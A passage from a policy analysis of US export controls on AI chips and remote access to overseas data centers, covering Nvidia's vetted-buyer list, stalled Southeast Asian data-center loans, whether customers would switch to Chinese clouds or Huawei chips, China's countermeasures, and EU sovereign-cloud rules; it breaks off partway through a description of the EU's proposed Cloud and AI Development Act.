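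### Nvidia's list of approved buyers

By mid-July 2026 Nvidia had created a "white list" of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips. Its refusal to sell to companies not on the list was legally neither a reporting duty nor a license requirement, but Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington. The Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters.

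In May, the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded chip exporters that they need a license to supply any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. The requirement dated from 2023, but the reminder made it riskier to sell without asking who owned the customer.

Nvidia tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Its staff visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed the people using the chips. More than half of its previous customers, notably neoclouds, failed the first review, and Nvidia removed them from its customer list. They could reapply after making changes.

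These checks resemble KYC but go much further than the 2024 Commerce proposal, which would mostly have involved collecting documents. A neocloud might fail because it was renting chips to a Chinese company that needed a license, or because it couldn't explain one of its shareholders to Nvidia's satisfaction. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* pointed out that companies that had done nothing wrong faced the second risk. Nvidia hadn't published its criteria, so a rejected company would have had to guess what to change. The number of companies that failed for each reason is unknown.

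Nvidia could have lost half of its customers without losing half of its sales. Suppose ten large buyers take 90% of the chips it sells in a region and 90 small buyers share the rest equally. If Nvidia dropped 51 of the small buyers, it would lose less than 6% of its sales there.

Nvidia might lose almost nothing by refusing to sell to a Malaysian neocloud, because AI chips are scarce and it can sell them to someone else. A web host that turns away a customer in Lagos, by contrast, loses the profit on that account. Chip suppliers also face serious legal risk. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two employees over an alleged scheme to move about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Suppliers can therefore overcomply at little cost to themselves, even though being refused chips can ruin a small cloud.

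The Next Web expected the refusals to send buyers to sellers that run fewer checks, which are increasingly Chinese chipmakers, but it named no buyer that had switched.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 mainly imposes two license requirements, one of which has a reporting exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

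The first requirement, the license for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese or Chinese-owned companies, applies worldwide. The cutoff is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, which Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The requirement also applies when a data center changes how it uses its chips. An operator that bought chips to serve a Malaysian bank would need a license before renting the same chips to a large Chinese customer. In practice, the operator has to keep checking who its customers are and who owns them as long as it has the chips. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already described limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments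 to managing how companies use computing power over time.

Operators with several sites have another problem, because the computing power of linked data centers counts together. Morrison Foerster advised them to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest. That could keep most of their business outside the requirement, but it would prevent them from moving spare capacity between the two groups of customers.

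The second requirement applies to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. For American-headquartered buyers, monthly reports replace this requirement, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The first requirement still applies to these buyers. Amazon, for example, can receive chips in Singapore without a license, but would need one to serve a large Chinese customer with them.

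Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or stop. Some may face trouble even if they stop, because the rule also includes claims about whether such arrangements were legal in the past. Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable, but lenders might not want to wait for a court ruling.

### Halted shipments

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that by December 1 Nvidia had told local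 partners the halt was temporary.

Most of this may be ordinary compliance, since sellers can't lawfully ship to a Malaysian buyer until it has a license. Nvidia would be overcomplying if it also stopped shipments to American-headquartered buyers, who need only the reports. Accounts of the halt mention no exception for these buyers, but they don't report that Nvidia stopped their orders either.

Brazil came under the same license requirement, but the reported halt covered only Southeast Asia. Brazil may have had fewer orders waiting, or Nvidia may have been reacting partly to suspected smuggling in Southeast Asia, where US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner.

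### Delayed loans

Most data centers in Southeast Asia depend on bank loans, and banks became cautious at once. A lender to a new data center expects the rent to repay the loan, so if the chips never arrive, the borrower may be unable to pay. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relayed a Bloomberg report of November 25 that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) describes four that add up to almost exactly that amount:

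| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, a Bain Capital company | $6.6 billion | Due diligence postponed |
| Aolani, a Singapore neocloud | $480 million | Bank asked more questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | A fund withdrew |

Bloomberg reported no canceled deals. Bridge accounts for 85% of the total, so the figure largely reflects one company's circumstances, and Bridge is an unusual case. It used to supply Megaspeed. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan had added chip-export terms to Bridge's loan by November 18, after the Bureau released the rule but before it took effect. The banks might have wanted these terms because of Megaspeed alone.

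Other companies have changed their plans. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-center supplier, paused its plan to list shares in the United States. *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis's review of the new policy, says data-center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

The halted shipments and frozen loans can be explained without coordination, since chip sellers and banks had each read the same rule. *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* (Wong, 2026) nevertheless called them a "coordinated pincer movement".

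### What the $12.58 billion measures

In early December, SemiAnalysis estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. That is about half of what all neoclouds earned in 2025, but AI cloud contracts often last several years. If this business was spread over five years, it would come to about $2.5 billion a year, or 0.4% of the world's current spending on cloud infrastructure.

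The figure also combines canceled contracts, which are lost revenue, with delayed ones, which might resume once a license arrives. The count came barely two weeks into a 90-day period for getting licenses, so a large share could be delays. The figure probably overlaps with the loan figure, because a data center that can't borrow also can't deliver the computing power it has promised.

Nanos and colleagues' figure of at least $11 billion for 2026 shouldn't be added to the $12.58 billion. It comes from trade statistics and appears to measure mainly AI servers that reached China through other countries. They estimate that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that would draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If some of the business that has now stopped was part of that trade, the rule was meant to stop it.

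### How much capacity serves Chinese companies

No public register shows who rents Southeast Asia's data centers. Garcia Herrero estimated from known owners and tenants that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45%. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across all four countries would be 63%.

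Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of that rented power comes from Southeast Asia, which would therefore supply around 15% of the total.

The range from 32% to 63% also shows how far the license requirements reach beyond Chinese customers. About one-third to two-thirds of the region's capacity has no Chinese link, but its operators still need licenses for new chips unless they are headquartered in the United States. New projects may depend more on Chinese tenants than existing ones do, so the share of blocked orders meant for other customers could be smaller.

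### Barred customers and costly checks

The reported losses have at least three causes. Some customers can't lawfully receive the service without a license. Some buyers could probably get a license but have to wait for it. Some companies have lost suppliers or lenders because proving compliance is slow or expensive.

| Business affected | Main cause | Relevance to a reporting mandate |
|---|---|---|
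| Large leases to ByteDance and other Chinese companies | Customer barred without a license | Very little |
| Servers for a Malaysian cloud with no Chinese customers | Waiting for a license | Some, if reporting also caused delays |
| Loan to a neocloud that must prove its chips are legal | Cost of checking, and doubt about licenses | Some |
| Neocloud that Nvidia dropped over an unexplained shareholder | Failed or incomplete check | Considerable |
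| American company's purchases for a site in Malaysia | No loss reported; monthly reports required | The closest match |

Barred customers probably account for most of the trouble with the four loans by value. Garcia Herrero reports that Bridge's ties to China are mainly through ByteDance, and without a license Bridge may lose that business no matter how carefully it checks its customers.

Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, is a better example of the burden of checking. The Qatari telecommunications company Ooredoo owns 49% of it, and Nokia and Nvidia also back it. It obtained a $3.1 billion loan in September. Yam News' *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心* (2026) reports that after the rule took effect, Citigroup, ING, Natixis and Singapore's UOB asked Zankore to explain the legal position of its chips. The reported questions concerned Zankore's right to buy chips, not a Chinese customer.

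Lenders are already asking more borrowers for proof of US licenses, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects them to go further. They might release money for chips only after seeing a license, and might make data-center operators require customers to disclose who actually uses the computing power and report changes of ownership.

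In this way, banks could turn a license requirement into something like a private compute mandate. A small cloud might have to satisfy the US government, Nvidia and several banks, each with its own forms and risk standards. The banks' checks would be much stricter than those in the 2024 proposal, because a bank with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake wants more certainty than a web host opening a ten-dollar account.

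The exemption for American companies offers the best chance to measure the effect of reporting alone. Researchers could compare how quickly American clouds expand in Malaysia, where their chip purchases now require monthly reports, and in Japan, which is outside the five-country requirement. They would have to leave out sites with large Chinese customers, because those need licenses in both countries. If expansion slowed in Malaysia but not in Japan, reporting might be part of the reason. Steady growth in both would suggest that large providers can easily handle the reports. Because the exporter reports on a buyer of chips, the comparison would reveal little about how a cloud's own customers react to identity checks.

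### Who gains

American cloud companies are the most likely to benefit in the five countries, because they can keep receiving chips while their rivals apply for licenses. The exemption depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on its size. CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda qualify, as Microsoft does, because they are American, while Nebius, based in Amsterdam, and Nscale, based in London, need licenses. Under the Diffusion Rule, both European companies could have applied for the same universal approval as Microsoft. The November rule is therefore more likely to shift sales from foreign companies to American ones than from small companies to large ones.

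Financing may still favor the largest companies. American hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction with profits and bond sales. In Southeast Asia, only 16% of capacity is in data centers that companies built for themselves. The rest is in buildings whose owners rent out space and rely mostly on bank loans for funding. When banks take longer to approve a loan, a neocloud may have to stop building, while Google can continue.

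Banks also seem more comfortable with hyperscalers as customers. Citi, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have asked data-center clients who ultimately uses their chips, focusing mainly on neoclouds, according to 中财网's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026). OCBC, one of the three, said most of its data-center business involved American hyperscalers and it had found no major compliance problems. Singapore's financial regulator first responded to the American rule by telling banks to stay alert to the risks rather than by retaliating.

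It is uncertain whether hyperscalers will rent the space that Chinese tenants leave. Garcia Herrero lists this among the signs to watch, along with canceled leases, chip rental prices and the number of licenses Washington approves. A hyperscaler might get the space cheaply, but it would need chips to fill it, and a building designed for ByteDance may not suit Amazon.

Some American companies don't benefit. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-center operators and are considering selling all four, but they may now have to accept lower prices. American cloud providers also lose any large Chinese customers that they served from overseas sites and can't get licenses for.

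Nvidia loses some sales in the region but gains influence over which neoclouds survive. It decides which buyers are on its list, and it has started helping some AI laboratories and cloud customers borrow for chips by guaranteeing their finances or promising to rent computing power from them. A neocloud with that support can reassure its banks more easily.

Some Chinese demand could move to the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. American landlords and power companies would then gain from a rule meant to restrict China's access to computing power, until the US government closed that route too.

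## Chinese clouds and chips as the alternative

American technology companies have long warned that if US rules make American computing harder to buy, customers in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia will turn to China's Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent. Losing customers to China would be worse for Washington than losing them to any other country, because China is the country it most wants to hold back.

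### Who made the argument and who rejected it

Companies made this argument most forcefully in early 2025, when they were fighting the AI Diffusion Rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that the rule would hand much of the market to Chinese competitors. Nvidia said it would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries facing limits on American chips would look elsewhere, and compared the danger to China's earlier success in selling 5G networks.

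Nvidia stood to sell fewer chips under the rule, which would also have constrained Oracle's and Microsoft's expansion abroad. The three companies were also objecting to quotas and licenses. A customer who can't get enough Nvidia chips has a much stronger reason to consider Huawei than one who has to file a report, so the warning could be wrong about reporting duties even if it was right about the Diffusion Rule.

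Patel and colleagues called it "incorrect" that Huawei and China could use the rule to gain influence overseas. A later SemiAnalysis review, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), supports that view. It argues that a memory shortage limits how many AI chips China can make, and that with more capacity China would be better able to export AI on its own chips. SemiAnalysis favors strict export controls, so it has a position to defend too.

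Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a related argument about China itself, that selling chips there would keep the country dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Institute for Security and Technology disagreed, because the sales didn't appear to be changing China's push to replace American chips with its own.

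### What has to be true for a customer to switch

A customer will switch to a Chinese supplier only if several things are true at once. It has to mind the American rule enough to look around. A Chinese company has to offer the service where the customer needs it, the service has to be good enough, and the customer has to trust the Chinese company about as much as the American one. The shares multiply:

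**share that switches = share that minds the rule × share with a Chinese offer × share for whom it is good enough × share that trusts it**

Each share is a percentage of the customers who remain after the previous step. With hypothetical shares of 10%, 70%, 50% and 40%, 1.4% of customers would switch. If the last three shares stayed the same, about 36% of customers would have to object to the rule for 5% to switch.

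Even that is an upper limit, because it ignores every supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. A Brazilian retailer that doesn't want to answer an American provider's questions can rent ordinary servers from a Brazilian or German host. It has fewer choices if it needs thousands of AI chips, but most of the other sellers also use Nvidia chips.

Companies' bank deposits didn't shift in response to automatic tax reporting, so probably only a small share of customers would mind a reporting duty. A much larger share would probably mind a license requirement that leaves a data center without chips.

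### Where Chinese clouds already compete

Chinese clouds are a real option in Southeast Asia. Alibaba ranked second by IaaS revenue in Malaysia and Indonesia in 2025 and third in Singapore, where its sales more than doubled, according to Gartner figures reported by TechNode Global. Its share of the Asia-Pacific market rose from 20.8% to 22.5%, but that market includes mainland China, where it ranked first.

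Alibaba Cloud, citing Gartner, put its share of the worldwide IaaS market at 7.7% in 2025, up from 7.2%. In Synergy's wider cloud market, its share has stayed near 4% for several years, and Huawei and Tencent have about 1% each. These worldwide figures include China, so they don't show how much business the three companies have won abroad.

Alibaba's latest results don't suggest a rush of new customers. Haranas reported that Alibaba's quarterly cloud revenue from outside customers rose 45% to $7.1 billion while the world market grew 55%. If Synergy counts the same sales, Alibaba's share of that market fell from about 4.5% to 4.2%. Alibaba could still have gained customers abroad while losing share at home.

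Some overseas customers of Chinese clouds are Chinese companies. Chen Jing, a researcher whom Ma (2026) interviewed for *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*, said that Chinese clouds were moving beyond mainly serving Chinese businesses overseas. A Chinese shopping app that rents from Alibaba in Jakarta has probably kept the supplier it used at home, in which case no American company has lost a customer.

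Outside Asia, published market shares are scarce. Fierce Network's *China’s cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* predicts that American companies will keep leading in the United States and Europe, and names the Middle East, Latin America and Asia-Pacific as the main areas of competition. *中国云计算市场规模3年后或突破2.5万亿，结构持续优化* (桐欣, 2026) reports that a Chinese government research institute similarly describes Asia-Pacific as the core of Chinese clouds' foreign business and the Middle East as a new source of growth.

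The companies are building quickly. In June Alibaba opened two more data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, partly to serve demand that Singapore couldn't accommodate, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). By September it had data centers in 31 regions and planned to enter Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands within a year, according to a press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Infrastructure and AI Portfolio to Accelerate Enterprise AI* (2026). The Dutch region opened five weeks later with two data centers, according to Thailand Business News' *Alibaba Cloud Launches First Public Cloud Region in the Netherlands* (2026).

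In Saudi Arabia, ByteDance's cloud business is preparing a region in the data centers of the telecom company Mobily, and Tencent has signed a preliminary agreement with a local technology firm. In Africa, Huawei opened a region in Egypt in 2024, and Alibaba entered South Africa and Mozambique in 2023 through a local partner, ITWeb Brainstorm reported.

Chen attributed the expansion to demand for AI, stricter rules on where data must be stored, and the need to secure computing power and electricity. He didn't mention US reporting requirements. His remarks appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has previously argued that US restrictions on cloud services will backfire, so it would have had good reason to print a comment about those requirements if he had made one.

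### Chinese models on American clouds

Chinese AI models have spread faster than Chinese clouds, and it is easy to confuse the two. Many of these models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the finished model and run it on their own or rented machines. Amazon and Microsoft both offer Chinese models on their clouds. A switch to a Chinese product can therefore take place at different levels:

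| What the customer chooses | Example | What American companies can still sell |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model | A Kenyan firm runs Alibaba's Qwen on Amazon's cloud | The cloud service and the chips |
| A Chinese cloud | A Thai retailer rents Nvidia chips from Alibaba | The chips |
| Chinese chips | A Malaysian operator buys Huawei processors | Neither the cloud service nor the AI chips |

Usage figures cover only the first of these. OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests to many different models and hosts. In the week of September 7–13, 2026, its customers used Chinese models to process almost 61.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to figures cited by Ma. The total isn't broken down by host, so an American company could have hosted a large part of that work.

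Despite the large number of tokens, this usage also represents a modest amount of cloud business. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, that week's usage would have cost about $31 million, or $1.6 billion over a year, which is around 0.24% of what the world now spends on cloud infrastructure. The total revenue from Chinese models must be larger, because OpenRouter handles only part of their traffic.

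### How many chips Huawei can spare

Huawei is the only Chinese company with a serious plan to sell AI chips abroad. On November 30 its cloud business began renting clusters of its new Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei had announced the date in September, so the launch was probably not a response to the new American license rule, which took effect 11 days before it.

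China's supply of domestically made AI chips is small by international standards. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese AI laboratories about four times as much computing power as all the chips China could make in 2026. That puts China's potential output at the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H200s. An H200 has about the same processing power as the older H100 but more memory. Under the Diffusion Rule, one approved company could have installed some 320,000 H100s in a single country, which is more processing power than China's entire output for the year.

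SemiAnalysis had been even more pessimistic. In September 2025 it estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips that year. It expected output to fall in 2026 because China's own memory industry could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. That forecast now looks too low. Huawei has since begun using memory it designs itself, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

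The shortage hasn't ended, though. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed a tight supply of components. It also has plenty of buyers in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there. Chinese companies would probably have bought any chips that Huawei sends to Egypt or Malaysia.

The performance gap makes the supply go less far. Garcia Herrero puts the 950DT at about 55% to 75% below the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022:

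**chips needed to match 1,000 H100s = 1,000 ÷ (1 − gap)**

That comes to between 2,200 and 4,000 Ascend chips, with extra costs for electricity, space and networking. Huawei would have to charge 25% to 45% of the price of an H100 for each chip to offer computing at the same price. By the same measure, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal 40,000 to 72,000 H100s. DeepSeek's chips could take up between a sixth and almost a third of China's estimated output for 2026, unless Huawei delivers them over several years.

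Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking many of them together, and it says clusters of up to 100,000 will soon be possible. Per-chip performance therefore understates what its systems can do on some tasks. The gap with Nvidia matters less for running a finished model than for training a new one. Leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia's chips but make more use of Chinese chips to run the trained models. A hospital in Cairo could therefore run a chatbot on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a company that used them to train a leading model would be taking a risk that DeepSeek mostly avoids.

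None of this matters to customers who rent ordinary servers, which don't need AI chips. Alibaba is probably good enough for them, but so are many local and European hosts.

### Malaysia's trial of the argument

Malaysia may be the first important case of a government choosing Chinese AI chips. In September it was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, as Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* described this as the first known instance of a foreign government opting for Chinese AI chips over American ones, but Malaysia hadn't announced a decision.

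The project's stated purpose is to keep sensitive government data in Malaysia. That is a reason to avoid any foreign cloud, but it doesn't by itself favor Huawei's chips over Nvidia's. Price or availability may have played a part, since Nvidia had tightened its checks on Malaysian buyers a few months earlier. If availability did, Malaysia would be responding to the risk of not getting chips.

Huawei's chips also expose buyers to US export controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that companies using Ascend chips could be breaking US export law, even outside China. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, pointed out that the warning covered the chips Malaysia was considering. The Diffusion Rule would have gone further by requiring approved buyers to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips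 or key networking equipment from China. A company that bought from Huawei could have lost its access to Nvidia's chips.

Other countries are at an earlier stage. In June, Huawei was only considering installing Ascend chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

The next few months should be more informative, because Nvidia has halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries just as Huawei's new service has gone on sale. If data-center operators there still don't turn to Huawei, a monthly report would be very unlikely to make them do so. If they do, the halted shipments will be the obvious cause, and the result will be weak evidence about the effect of reporting.

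### Alibaba's Nvidia chips and the checks that come with them

Switching to a Chinese cloud doesn't always avoid American rules. Chinese companies have offered computing power from the latest American chips at data centers in Southeast Asia, and could lease it to customers anywhere. But the November license rule restricts Alibaba more severely than Amazon because Alibaba is headquartered in China, so a customer who leaves Amazon to escape paperwork may find that Alibaba has no new Nvidia chips to rent.

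Customers who switch to a Chinese cloud may also face identity checks. Chinese law requires companies to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration, and Alibaba asks customers who want servers in mainland China to register under their real names. Its checks at data centers abroad may be lighter, depending on local law and how much fraud it faces.

Some US checks apply to advanced chips even in Chinese clouds. Under the US licensing terms for certain chip exports to China, a foreign company that rented H200s in a Chinese data center might have to identify itself to a company subject to Chinese law.

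### Whom customers trust

Trust is the hardest condition to measure. CSIS's *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition* argues that customers have good reason to fear Chinese clouds, because China's national intelligence law obliges providers to cooperate with any government request. It acknowledges that the United States has faced similar charges since the Snowden disclosures, but argues that American companies try to protect their foreign sales by showing independence from their government.

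The American Security Project's *Global Government Cloud Partnerships* similarly says that Washington and Beijing can both make their companies hand over sensitive data, but that Washington does so under strict and transparent conditions. Both judgments come from Washington think tanks, and officials in Jakarta or Riyadh might see less difference between the two governments. The same project found that nearly all governments already use major American clouds, Chinese ones or both for their own data.

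Governments may also worry about losing service, as happened to the Indian refiner Nayara. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) starts from the fact that Washington and Beijing have both shown they can use their companies' networks as weapons. A country on bad terms with Washington could reasonably consider Alibaba the safer choice, while one in a territorial dispute with China could conclude the opposite.

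Buying chips requires less trust than renting cloud capacity. If Malaysia owns its Ascend chips and runs them in its own building, Huawei doesn't hold the data or know who the users are. Malaysia would still depend on Huawei for repairs and software updates, but Beijing couldn't simply order Huawei to copy files it doesn't have. Purchases of Huawei's chips are therefore weak evidence that customers would also trust its cloud.

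In October, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and the Chinese government replied that its companies provide safe and reliable services (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Some allies may follow the American example, but others may see the order mainly as protection for American companies.

### Beijing's countermeasures

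China has responded to American restrictions by limiting what its own companies buy and what it sells abroad. In September 2025 its internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US export limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. In early 2026 Nvidia reportedly halted production of H200s for China while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, then resumed in mid-March once it had approvals.

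These directions cost Nvidia sales that Washington would have allowed. They may also make China a weaker alternative for other countries for now, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia need more of Huawei's scarce chips. In the longer run, guaranteed customers at home could help Huawei expand production and eventually export more.

Beijing's strongest weapon is its control of minerals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. The main measures followed American restrictions or tariffs:

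| Chinese measure | American action shortly before | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Controls on advanced memory and chipmaking equipment | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025: licenses for exports of seven rare earths | Higher tariffs | In force |
| October 2025: controls on five more rare earths, and on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths | Extension of a trade blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

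The October 2025 rules came closest to copying the American approach. They would have covered products made outside China containing Chinese rare earths, just as US rules cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing paused the rules for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) gives the later date for gallium and the other metals.

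The American blacklist extension required exporters to check whether a customer was at least half owned by blacklisted firms. If it was, the exporter needed a license it was unlikely to get. Beijing had much more reason to object to the license requirement than to the ownership check.

China's reaction to the November rule fits the same pattern. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction." Both ministries complained of interference in trade between China and other countries, but neither objected to the monthly reports that the rule requires for American buyers.

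If Commerce required American clouds to report on Chinese customers, Beijing might tell those customers not to answer questions about their owners. China's Data Security Law of 2021 already forbids companies to give foreign courts or law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official permission. American providers would have to drop customers who refused to answer, even though neither government had banned the sale.

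## European sovereign-cloud rules

Unlike China, which has answered American restrictions with its own, the EU has mostly written rules about which clouds its public bodies may use. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service built so that a government or region controls its data, operation or ownership. The most disputed requirement is immunity from foreign law, meaning that no foreign government can legally compel the provider to hand over data or stop service. American companies sell far more cloud services in Europe than in China, so if a compute reporting mandate provoked rules like these, the lost sales could easily exceed the cost of reporting.

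### How American law reaches a server in Frankfurt

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). When investigators have a warrant or another legal order, a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, gave intelligence agencies the power to compel American providers to help monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

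Both powers depend on who controls the data, so a ministry gains little legal protection by choosing Amazon's data center in Frankfurt. Neither law requires a provider to ask who its customers are. But a compute mandate would add to the files that American authorities could demand, for example by making providers record who owns each corporate customer.

European governments also fear losing cloud services altogether. The Centre for European Reform (2026) gives the example of a US president ordering companies to stop serving Europe because Europe had not followed his wishes. Encryption gives customers some protection against a warrant, but it doesn't prevent a provider from cutting off service.

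### France's ownership limits

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced its SecNumCloud certification in 2016 as a security standard. In March 2022, ANSSI added protection from non-European law. A certified provider must have its head office in the EU, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24% individually or 39% together. Certification is voluntary, but since 2021 French policy has directed the state's most sensitive data to certified clouds.

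Amazon, Microsoft and Google can't meet these limits themselves, so Microsoft and Google supply their technology to French companies. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud and office software. S3NS, controlled by Thales, offers Google's cloud and obtained the certificate in December 2025. The French companies run the machines, while Microsoft and Google still earn money from the software. But the US government could forbid Microsoft or Google to send updates, and without security updates the French clouds would probably soon become unsafe.

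### The dispute over a European certificate

The EU has been trying since 2019 to replace national certificates such as SecNumCloud with a single one, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft in December 2020. By 2022, drafts reserved the highest certification level for providers immune from foreign law. France, Italy and Spain supported this restriction. The Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and several others objected, partly because it would leave buyers fewer providers to choose from.

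In March 2024, less than two months after Commerce proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers, a new draft dropped the immunity requirement, the rule American companies disliked most, and relied on disclosure instead. This is the most direct evidence available on how the EU reacted to the American proposal, and it suggests that the proposal didn't provoke stricter rules, though one draft in a long negotiation can't settle the matter.

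The EU hadn't adopted the scheme by June 2026, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would instead add sovereignty requirements to public purchasing.

### What American companies promise

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German companies run it separately from Amazon's other regions, but Amazon owns those companies. Microsoft keeps European customers' data in Europe and promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services.

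In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened. Microsoft can contest a US order for data but has to comply if it loses, and Amazon or Google would be in the same position.

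The Commission also concluded in its 2026 proposal that these special versions for Europe "do not address the core sovereignty issues" of foreign law and possible disruption.

### From a scoring system to a law

The Commission first wrote sovereignty criteria for its own purchases, publishing its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a tender worth up to €180 million. It rated bidders from 0 to 4 on eight objectives and combined the results into a weighted score. Exposure to foreign law counted for 10% of that score, and the supply chain for 20%. A bidder with no protection from American law could therefore make up the lost points on other objectives, as long as it met the tender's minimum for exposure to foreign law.

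The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission proposed on June 3, 2026, would apply to public bodies throughout the EU. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, describes it as an attempt to scale up ideas that France tried in SecNumCloud. The European Commission's *Annexes* (2026) set out four levels of assurance, and a provider must meet the lower ones to reach a higher one:

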